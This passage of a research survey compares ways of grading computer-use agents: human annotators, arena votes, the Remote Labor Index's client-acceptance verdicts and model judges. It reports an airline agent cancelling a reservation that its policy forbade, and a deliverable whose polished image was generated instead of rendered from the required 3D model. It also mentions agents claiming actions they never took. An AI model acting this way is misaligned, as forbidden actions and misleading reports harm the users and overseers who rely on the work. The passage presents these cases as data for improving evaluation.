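The direction of the changes doesn't show whether people were correcting their own mistakes or deferring to the judge. Before the second stage, the combined human verdict differed from the judge's on about 22 of the 106 runs, and in about 18 of those the people said success and the judge said failure. Either explanation would therefore produce mostly changes from success to failure. About ten differences remained afterwards, so the annotators did not always accept the judge's verdict. Missed failures probably explain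 a good part of the 31 changes, since the examples are specific and easy to check, but those examples come from one annotator. A cleaner test would be to show people some deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many they accept.

If all 34 changes were corrections, the annotators were initially right on at most 83% of runs. That is lower than the 88% implied by assuming their errors were independent, which would mean pairs of annotators often missed the same failure.

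The experiment also shows why the order of labelling matters. Kappa between the judge and the combined human labels rose from 0.39 in the first stage to 0.63 in the second. Labels that people give after reading a judge's verdict can't independently test that judge, even if the labels themselves have improved.

### Successes that a second reader rejected

Rosset and colleagues also checked labels from *AgentRewardBench*. One expert re-read 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had called successes. In all 30, the agent had stopped within its step limit. The expert rejected eight, or 27%. With such a small sample, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%. The expert did not re-read any failures, so this check could only lower the number of successes.

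Part of the difference may come from different definitions of success. *AgentRewardBench* annotators judge whether the actions achieved the goal, and answer separate questions about side effects and repetition. If an agent buys the right product and several irrelevant ones, they can mark the run as a success with side effects. Rosset and colleagues would fail it, because they assume that a reasonable user would not accept unrequested purchases. They also fail runs in which the agent makes claims that the screenshots contradict or don't support, but they allow small inaccuracies such as rounding $5.95 to $6. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of labelled desktop runs, a run likewise succeeds only if the final state matches the instruction and the agent caused no harmful side effects.

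Side effects probably do not explain all eight rejections, though the paper doesn't divide them by cause. When *AgentRewardBench* tested a model judge on side effects, only about 7% of its warnings matched the annotators' labels. Unless the judge did worse than guessing, the annotators saw side effects in at most about 7% of runs, or two in thirty. Different standards for unsupported answers could account for some of the other rejections.

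Rosset and colleagues illustrate only one of the eight rejected runs. The agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a mattress advertisement whose picture was a phone screenshot, and the annotator accepted it. The run fails under both definitions, so the original label was a mistake. The other seven rejections could reflect similar mistakes, differences of definition or judgements on which the expert was too strict.

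Errors in the human labels can make rule-based evaluators look worse than they are. In *AgentRewardBench*, these evaluators passed only 55.9% of the runs that annotators called successes. If 27% of those successes were really failures, and the evaluators correctly rejected every one of them, they would have passed about 76% of the real successes. Even under this assumption, which is the most favourable to the evaluators, they would have missed about 24% of the successful runs, compared with 44% if all the human labels were correct.

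### A person's mistakes in 720 small judgements

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) counts human errors in more detail. Its benchmark has 130 long web-research tasks, with answers that can run to thousands of words. Each task has its own grading script, which splits the requirements into many yes-or-no checks and uses a model for most of them. A typical check is whether a wardrobe costs less than the user's limit, or whether a cited page supports the agent's claim.

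To test the scripts, the developers had one person make the same checks by hand. This evaluator had not worked on the scripts but knew the tasks well from an earlier analysis of agents' errors. The sample covered 15 tasks with two answers each, which came to 720 judgements. The evaluator and the scripts differed on 35 of them, and a developer then went through those 35 with the evaluator:

- In 27 cases, the person had made the mistake.
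- In three, the model had been too strict or too lenient.
- In four, the evidence was in a collapsed part of a web page, which the automatic capture had missed.
- In one, two cited sources gave different years, and the evaluator had relied on the wrong one.

The person therefore made at least 27 errors (3.8% of checks), while the scripts made seven (1.0%). Each answer in the sample had 24 checks on average, so if the errors were independent, the person would have made at least one error in about 60% of the answers.

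The comparison probably makes the scripts look more accurate than they are, because the person who helped decide each case had experience building them and looked only at the disagreements. If the evaluator and a script made the same mistake, nobody would have found it. The study also had only one evaluator, who may have been more or less careful than most. Still, the evaluator knew the tasks well and got dozens of simple factual checks wrong, which the developers attribute to the mental effort of checking many claims in long answers. A grader who has to follow several hundred screens of an expense claim faces a similar problem.

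On the collapsed pages, however, the person did better than the scripts by finding information that the automatic capture had left out.

### Labelling every step

Graders can also judge each step separately instead of judging the whole run at once. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach for 305 desktop tasks. A language model divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and people corrected the lists. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For instance, an agent has to create a presentation before it can add an agenda slide.

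Annotators then went through one recorded run of each task. For each of roughly 16,800 steps, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible in the environment, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels. The written guidelines settle many borderline cases. Clicking "New Slide" counts as progress if a slide appears, but checking an already finished slide does not. If the environment makes a subgoal impossible, no step counts as progress towards it.

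A more experienced reviewer also labelled every run without seeing the annotator's work. If the reviewer disagreed with the annotator on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back for rework. Wang and colleagues added this blind pass because reviewers who only commented on someone else's labels found it hard to give thorough feedback on runs that took annotators 5 to 20 hours.

| Question about each step | Kappa between annotator and reviewer |
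|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.987 |
| Is the subgoal possible here? | 0.847 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 |

Graders agreed least on whether a subgoal was possible and whether a step made progress. An option can seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. A change to a program can add the requested function but also introduce a bug, so a grader could defend either answer about whether it made progress.

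All four values are far above the 0.45 that Rosset and colleagues found for process verdicts. Narrower questions and detailed rules probably explain much of the difference. The choice of tasks matters too, because annotators rated each goal for clarity and safety on a five-point scale and skipped every task that scored below five. The high kappas are therefore weak evidence of how well people would agree on the vague requests that real users often make. Wang and colleagues also do not state whether the annotators' labels came from before or after the reviewers' feedback. If they used the later labels, the figures are too high.

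Step labels show how far an agent got and how efficiently it worked, which a check of the final state cannot. If one agent fails at the first subgoal and another at the ninth, a script that looks for the finished document gives both a zero. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once for 59 irrelevant steps. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 4.9 steps on average for each subgoal it completed, while Minimax M3 needed 21.2. On impossible subgoals, Claude Opus 5 spent 9.5 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

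Claude Opus 5 completed all feasible subgoals in 75.7% of the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld. The 7.7-point difference is not the share of runs in which a final-state check hides a failure, because the two benchmarks have different tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* tasks need 3.45 applications on average, against 1.34 in OSWorld. In addition, a model judge produced the 75.7% and the step counts used to compare models, while human labels were used to choose and test that judge. Measuring how many failures a final-state check hides would require grading the same runs by final state and by subgoal.

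Subgoal counts add information to the task scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6%, yet they finished almost the same share of tasks, 74.8% and 75.7%. Claude Opus 5 must have missed more subgoals per failed task, on average, so a developer would look for different problems in the two models.

The labelled runs averaged 55 steps and had at most 149. At four labels per step, a 300-step run would need 1,200 labels, so having people grade every step suits a sample of long runs better than a whole leaderboard.

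### Practices that improve human labels

Written criteria help most when graders disagree about what the instruction requires. The criteria should specify before grading begins whether a side effect fails the run, how much evidence an answer needs and which substitutions a user would accept. A benchmark can also remove unclear tasks, as *OSWorld-Pro* did.

Calibration runs show whether graders apply the criteria as intended. Rosset and colleagues used ten practice runs with reference labels, and Wang and colleagues required each annotator to pass two sample tasks. Neither study compares trained annotators with untrained ones, so how much the training helps is unknown. The annotators in the two-stage experiment still disagreed on a fifth of the outcomes after their practice runs.

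A second grader catches evidence the first missed, and a third can decide when they differ. If each is right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, this arrangement gives the right verdict about 96% of the time. The gain is smaller when graders tend to overlook the same failures. The graders should record their verdicts before they talk to each other or see a model's reasoning, because only those first verdicts can be used to measure independent agreement. If they also cite the steps behind each verdict, as in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the third grader can go straight to the disputed evidence.

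Adding more graders does not help when the recording never showed the state they need to check. The benchmark has to save the files, database records and settings when the agent stops, and let graders open them.

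## Votes by users and acceptance by clients

Some requests, such as making a presentation look more professional, have no reference answer, and criteria for them are hard to write in advance. Two projects have people judge the whole result instead. In Computer Agent Arena, users set a task and vote for the better of two agents. For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a client would accept an agent's work in place of a professional's.

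### How Computer Agent Arena collects votes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, describe a website where anyone can give agents a task on a computer in the cloud. A session goes as follows:

1. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu and one of more than 600 prepared desktops. They can also upload a file, open a web page or copy in a code repository.
2. The user writes the task.
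3. The platform picks two agents at random and runs them at the same time on identical virtual machines. An agent can stop to ask the user a question.
4. The user watches the two recordings side by side without knowing which agents made them. They vote for one or declare a tie, and mark each run correct, partially correct or wrong.
5. The platform reveals the agents' names.

The voters wrote the tasks, so, unlike hired annotators, they don't have to guess what the instructions meant. To check how much other people would agree, Wang and colleagues had three annotators each label 100 runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa, was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference.

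The platform collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from volunteers and 1,645 from paid workers. The team then removed duplicate and off-topic tasks, sessions with technical faults, and agents that did very badly. That left 2,201 votes, 682 of them from paid workers, so the filter kept about 86% of the volunteers' votes but only 41% of the paid workers' votes. The ranking therefore depends heavily on just 237 volunteers who sought out a site for testing agents.

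The filter also removed tasks that need an online account or a payment. This excludes a lot of office work, such as expense claims that draw on a real inbox and bank account.

### From votes to a ranking

Simply counting wins would penalise an agent that happened to face strong opponents. The platform instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. The probability that agent $L$ beats agent $R$ is

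$$\Pr(L \succ R) = \frac{e^{\beta_L}}{e^{\beta_L} + e^{\beta_R}}$$

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess:

$$E_m = 400 \log_{10}(e^{\beta_m}) + 1000$$

Combining the two formulas gives the probability in terms of ratings:

$$\Pr(L \succ R) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_L)/400}}$$

Only the difference between two ratings matters. About a third of the votes were ties, which the platform records as half a win for each agent.

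| Agent | Rating | Votes | Runs that users marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
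| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 27 points, so it should win about 54% of their contests. It should win about 88% of its contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wang and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals of the top two agents do not overlap, but this is hard to reconcile with the number of votes. A rough calculation gives each agent a margin of error of 25 to 30 points either way, about as large as the gap between them. For the three agents with about 110 votes, the margin is more than 50 points. The broad order is more stable. When the team randomly altered 10% of the votes, only about 7% of the pairs of agents changed order, and when they altered 30%, about 20% did.

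### Which agents changed places

Wang and colleagues compared the ranking with published results on OSWorld and on two benchmarks that use live websites, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Their chart covers five agents:

| Agent | Place by votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
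| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The vote rankings in this table follow the leaderboard. The chart instead puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5, probably because it uses an earlier set of votes.

Among these five agents, the only change in ranking from OSWorld is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap places, although the paper describes "striking ranking reversals". Operator's fall from first place on WebVoyager is larger, but people or model judges grade WebVoyager, so this fall is not evidence against grading by scripts.

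The clearest reversal involves CoAct-1, an agent that writes and runs code as well as clicks. It completed 60.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the best published result at the time, yet it came fifth in the arena. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical tasks but often used code where clicking would have worked better. Some of its errors never appeared on screen.

### What voters preferred

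Correctness influenced votes the most. Agents with more correct runs won more often, and speed hardly mattered. When both agents were correct, the winner took on average only 1.15 fewer steps and about two seconds less time.

Interaction came next. Agents won most often when they asked the user one or two questions, rather than none or many. Voters also favoured agents that noticed and corrected their own mistakes, and disliked agents that kept repeating an action. These are only correlations, so asking questions may not itself win votes. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, for example, were good at asking but may have won for other reasons.

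In one session, the user asked the agent to encrypt a PDF with a given password and check the result by reopening the file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the password, saved and closed the file, then reopened it with the password. UI-TARS-1.5 repeatedly typed the password into a box that did not respond. The user preferred Claude but marked UI-TARS-1.5 partially correct. A script that tried to open the file would probably have given UI-TARS-1.5 no credit. It also would not have detected whether Claude had reopened the file, unless it read a log of the actions.

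Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that they believe scripted benchmarks tend to miss:

- **Lost information.** Agents forgot intermediate goals when they had to convert several files or compile a season's statistics.
- **Guessing.** When an instruction left out a file path or another detail, many agents guessed instead of asking.
- **Clumsy control.** Agents scrolled wrongly, clicked on things that were not buttons, or added text where they should have replaced it.

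A script would also fail many of these runs, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Guessing at missing information is the best example of a real gap in what benchmarks test, because complete instructions give agents no reason to ask. The later OSWorld 2.0 includes a few tasks with missing information.

### Why the rankings differ

Users may vote on criteria that a script does not check. The arena's correctness marks help to test this because they come from the same users and runs as the votes. CoAct-1 ranks fourth by correctness and fifth by votes, so users' preference for a certain working style does not explain its fall. Style may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook UI-TARS-1.5. Users marked almost equal shares of the two agents' runs correct, but the 48-point gap between the agents' ratings is probably too large to be chance. Operator gained even more from preference, ranking sixth by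 correctness and fourth by votes.

CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its rank could plausibly be anywhere from third to eighth. But it trails Claude Sonnet 4 by 124 points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain why it isn't first.

The tasks also differ. Arena instructions average about 17 words and often leave out details. A GPT-4o model sorted 1,000 of them by their similarity to OSWorld tasks, which gave 207 similar tasks and 793 others. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the similar tasks than on the others. The comparison is useful because users judged both groups in the same way. But 207 tasks provide only about 60 votes per agent, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 70 points either way, and the ratings in the chart span only about 120 points. The result is consistent with the idea that the choice of tasks affects the rankings, but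 it is too noisy to establish this.

Researchers cannot use the arena data to test for faulty scripts, because no script graded the arena runs and no arena user voted on OSWorld runs. Voters may also have mistakenly marked some of CoAct-1's work as wrong because the recordings did not show its code running. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have users and scripts grade the same runs, then inspect the files wherever the grades differed.

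### The Remote Labor Index

An agent can win a vote with work that nobody would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a fixed standard by comparing agents' work with that of paid professionals. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

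An agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's work.

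The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They ruled out an AI judge because agents lacked the skill with professional software needed to grade a 3D model or a video.

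A later attempt to automate the grading supports that decision. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that opens both sets of files in real applications. The Center, which created the index with Scale AI, calibrated the judge on older agents, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

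| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models roughly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. One of GPT-5.5's projects included a polished picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and malformed. Graders could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

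Human evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost all of the work failed at launch, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the figure is the average agreement between pairs of evaluators, about 8.4% of deliverables got a split vote, while a majority accepted only about 1.75%. Kappa would then be about 0.15 to 0.35. Mazeika and colleagues expect raw agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

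### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent at launch in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with the post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a rate of 41.3%, the highest so far.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
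|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the margin of error for Claude Fable 5.2 is about six percentage points either way. The half-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 amounts to one project.

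Larger budgets and a changed setup contributed to the rise, along with better models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. By the time it tested Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed $150 per project for that model and $50 for others, with up to 24 hours of work. It had also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. A customer could do the same, so the higher rates are real, but they measure the setup as well as the model.

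Rubric scores can be much higher than client acceptance rates. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on their own organisation's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they expect of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, while clients in the Remote Labor Index would have accepted only about a fifth of their projects. The two sets of tasks differ, but a rubric also gives partial credit for unfinished work.

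The index's evaluators grade the deliverables and do not review the agent's steps, so harmful side effects outside the delivered files would not count. Agents also do not have to operate the screen. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects from a command line and only two when it operated the screen. The rise to 41.3% is therefore strong evidence that agents produce better work, but only weak evidence that they have become better at operating a screen.

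### What these judgements can miss

A rating measures only how agents compare with one another. Claude Sonnet 4 led the arena although users marked just 52% of its runs correct. A tie between two failed runs counts the same as a tie between two successful ones.

Researchers cannot exactly repeat many arena tasks because websites change. The two agents in each pair work at the same time, so the individual votes are fair, but the mix of tasks can drift over the months. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by giving every new model the same projects, 230 of which are private.

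Both methods can miss hidden errors. Arena users see only the recordings. Remote Labor Index evaluators can open the files, but they averaged 11.4 minutes per verdict and could miss a wrong measurement in a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the accepted work to remove false passes, a step that can only lower the automation rate. The evaluators also know which work is the professional's reference, and this could bias them towards it.

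Old votes don't cover newer agents, and the arena's published ranking stops at models from 2025. A new agent needs votes against agents already in the ranking before its rank is reliable. The arena also stops every run after 50 steps, about a tenth of the length of the expense run in OSWorld 2.0. When Wang and colleagues cut 100 pairs of recordings to 15 steps and collected new votes, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.71 with the original. An agent's rank on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its rank on tasks of several hundred steps.

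## Model judges compared with human labels

A model judge can grade tasks that have no grading script, and it costs far less than a person, but its verdicts may differ from a person's. The judge built for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as human evaluators did. Other judges make the opposite mistake and reject a lot of good work.

### Scripts, judges and people on the same runs

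In 2025, *AgentRewardBench* compared the benchmarks' own scripts and 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 web-agent runs. Experts had labelled 83.8% of the runs the scripts passed as successes (precision), and the scripts passed 55.9% of all the runs the experts had labelled as successes (recall). None of the model judges reached a precision of 70%.

The two measures together determine how far a grader distorts an agent's score:

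$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{true successes}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the scripts, this ratio is 0.67, so they reported a third fewer successes than the experts did. A judge with 70% precision and 80% recall would have a ratio of 1.14. Its total would be closer than the scripts' total to the experts' total, even though 30% of its passes would be wrong.

Many of these runs were also easy to grade. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that 707 of them hit the step limit, and that the experts judged only 6.2% of those successful, compared with 52.4% of the other runs. A judge could therefore agree with the experts on about 94% of the runs that hit the limit by failing them all without reading them. The runs where the agent stopped on its own are a better test.

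The judge models in that comparison are now old. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) repeated the three-way comparison on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark for an airline and a shop. The agents read and change records by calling tools, so there are no screens, and the judge reads a transcript of messages and tool calls. Two annotators labelled 120 of the 2,160 runs without seeing any automatic verdict, and Im weighted these runs to represent the whole set.

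The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with people on task success in 58.4% of runs, against 81.8% for the benchmark's scripts. Of all runs, 39.9% were false passes by the judge and 1.8% were false fails. People called 56.8% of the runs successes, so these shares can be converted into error rates that are comparable with other studies:

| Grader | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Balanced accuracy |
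|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scripts | 16% | 20% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 3% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the company's policy | 88% | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 73% |
| Two-fact check | 50% | 3% | 73% |

GPT-4.1 mini did little better than a judge that passes everything. On the full set it passed about 96% of the runs. When Im asked it to judge each run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but a judge that passed runs at random at roughly the same pass rate would agree with itself about 90% of the time.

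The two-fact check in the last row uses no model. It checks whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. Most of its false passes occur because it accepts changes with the wrong content. It also requires someone to specify in advance which tasks call for a change. It still matched GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge than GPT-4.1 mini.

### A forbidden cancellation

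In one run, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The script fails the run because the database has changed, but the judge passes it.

The annotators confirmed 11 runs in which an agent made a change it should not have made. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, passed all 11. Its prompt left out the airline's policy, which could explain its verdict on the cancellation, but it still passed all 11 when Im added the policy. Im had also shortened long transcripts, which might have removed evidence the judge needed. With the full text, it passed 10.

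GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones, and its agreement with people on task success fell from 73.7% to 58.0%.

The annotators found policy questions hard too. Their kappa on whether the agent had complied was only 0.31, even after they met to agree on criteria. The comparison on task success is more solid because the annotators agreed more often, with a kappa of 0.69. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same organisation. Im's results also come from only two kinds of customer service, so they give little evidence of how well the same models would judge a recording of a desktop.

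### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, from Rosset and colleagues, is a judge for web tasks that splits the work into many small questions. One of its example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. The verifier goes through these stages:

1. **Writing the criteria.** A model reads the task, but not the run, and lists what the agent has to achieve, with points for each item. Here the agent must identify the product, find it on Amazon and proceed as far as the payment step.
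2. **Matching the screenshots.** A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the most relevant few for each one. Screenshots of the magazine article go with the first criterion, and screenshots of the checkout go with the third.
3. **Scoring twice.** The verifier first scores the run from the agent's text and actions alone, then again with the selected screenshots. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot wins. In this run the agent had misspelled the brand "Cardon" as "Caron" and lost a point.
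4. **Checking for side effects.** A separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user did not request. On another task the user asked only for a comparison of shipping options, and the agent put the product in the shopping cart.
5. **Giving the verdicts.** The verifier gives a process grade and an outcome grade, and lists where the run went wrong.

The process grade is the points earned divided by the points available, and 80% counts as a success. Some criteria apply only under a condition, such as reporting the price of a window seat if a direct flight exists. If there is no direct flight, the verifier removes that criterion from both totals.

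The model writes the criteria before it sees the run, so it cannot tailor them to what the agent did. In early versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had met. Early versions also included criteria for things the user had not asked for. In a task to find a concert in Nashville and then some songs by the performers, the early verifier also required ticket information and web links, so it gave the agent 5 points out of 9 and failed it. Without those extra requirements, the same run earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

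The criteria also have to be independent, or the verifier deducts points for the same mistake more than once. In one task, the user wanted the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent picked Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier deducted points for the choice, but not again for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome still counts as a failure because the final answer is wrong.

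### Few false passes, many false fails

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer in a single prompt, without the list of actions. WebJudge first extracts key points from the task, then selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the full list of actions. It does not see the final answer, because an agent may claim things it has not done. Neither of them writes criteria with points. The comparison used 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by outside annotators:

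| Judge | Model | False passes, in-house | False fails, in-house | False passes, outside | False fails, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

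The Universal Verifier hardly ever passes a failed run, but it rejects about three in ten successful ones. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks would therefore score about 35%. The verifier is more useful for choosing training examples than for measuring success rates, because a false pass in training data does more harm than a discarded success.

Both sets of labels favour the Universal Verifier, because its developers refined it on the in-house runs over 32 experiments and the outside annotators had seen its verdicts before they gave the labels used in the table. Against the labels the annotators gave before seeing the verdicts, its false-fail rate is 62% and its kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore depends on the later labels. Some of the early labels were mistakes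 that the verifier helped people notice, so its true error rate probably lies between the rates measured against the early and later labels.

Even with the favourable labels, its lead on the outside runs is modest, with a balanced accuracy of about 80% against 77% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. The lead is larger on the in-house runs, at roughly 83% against 73%.

The choice of judge can change a published score more than a new generation of agents does. Fara-7B, Microsoft's small web agent, scores 74.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's usual judge and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier. An agent based on GPT-5 scores 90.6% and 71.0%. The verifier's error rates do not carry over from one benchmark to another. Correcting the 71.0% for its error rates on human-labelled runs gives a true success rate above 100%, so it must have made fewer false fails on the GPT-5 agent's runs than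 on the labelled ones.

### A judge that inspects the machine

All these judges work from a recording. VAGEN, Cui and colleagues' verifier agent, can also use the computer after the agent it is grading has stopped. It first gets the final screenshot and a summary of that agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning, since a weak agent often describes things that did not happen.

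If this evidence is clear, VAGEN gives its verdict immediately. If not, it selects earlier screenshots to open. It runs shell commands or Python code, or clicks through the applications, only if the recording is still inconclusive. For example, an agent asked to buy a book has to search for it, order it and pay, but VAGEN only needs to open the order page to check the purchase.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN and several other judges on OSWorld-Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model in every judge. They used the scripts' verdicts as labels, corrected where both annotators had found a false fail.

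| Judge | Evidence | Accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs | Accuracy on UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| WebRL | Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| ProRe | Recording, plus checks by a second agent | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | Recording, plus its own checks | 92.9% | 93.4% |

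The figures for UI-TARS-1.5-7B look better than they are, because a judge that marked every run as a failure would be right about 70% of the time. VAGEN rejected 4.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful runs and passed about 12% of its failed ones, the latter calculated from VAGEN's precision. That is a much better balance than the Universal Verifier's, though on different tasks.

Access to the machine accounts for most of VAGEN's lead over the judges that only read. Without it, VAGEN's agreement with the original scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, close to FullTrajEval's 78.1%. Removing its access to old screenshots instead lowered agreement to 80.5%. In one of the two tests, the same model did the tasks and judged them, which could have led to favouritism. But agreement was still 82.0% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, so favouritism is unlikely to explain much of VAGEN's accuracy.

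A judge like this needs the machine as the agent left it and must not alter the evidence. Cui and colleagues told it not to change anything, had it repeat its checks, and took a majority vote, which improved accuracy further. They recommend read-only access for real systems, where a careless check could delete a file or place an order.

### AgentHorizon's paired recordings

OSWorld's tasks are short. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. More than 80% of the tasks use exactly two applications. People made all the recordings, on Windows, macOS and Linux.

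Annotators wrote the instructions in pairs that differ in one requirement, then recorded themselves doing both. Each recording is a success when judged against its own instruction, but a complete and competent-looking failure when judged against the other. In one such failure, the instruction requires a logo containing a triangle, and the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file. The judge has to detect the wrong shape to grade the recording correctly.

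After review, the benchmark had 1,373 items, 523 successes and 850 failures. The researchers set aside 162 for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models each judged every item eight times. The 528 items with no more than 18 correct verdicts out of 24 form the hard set, and the other 683 form the simple set.

Some judges received the whole recording in one prompt. Others ran inside a coding agent, where they could read the list of actions and open the screenshots they wanted. These are some of the results:

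| Judge | Access to the recording | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures rejected, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, simple set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opens files | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opens files | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | One prompt | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Opens files | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
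| Qwen 3.6 27B | Opens files | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
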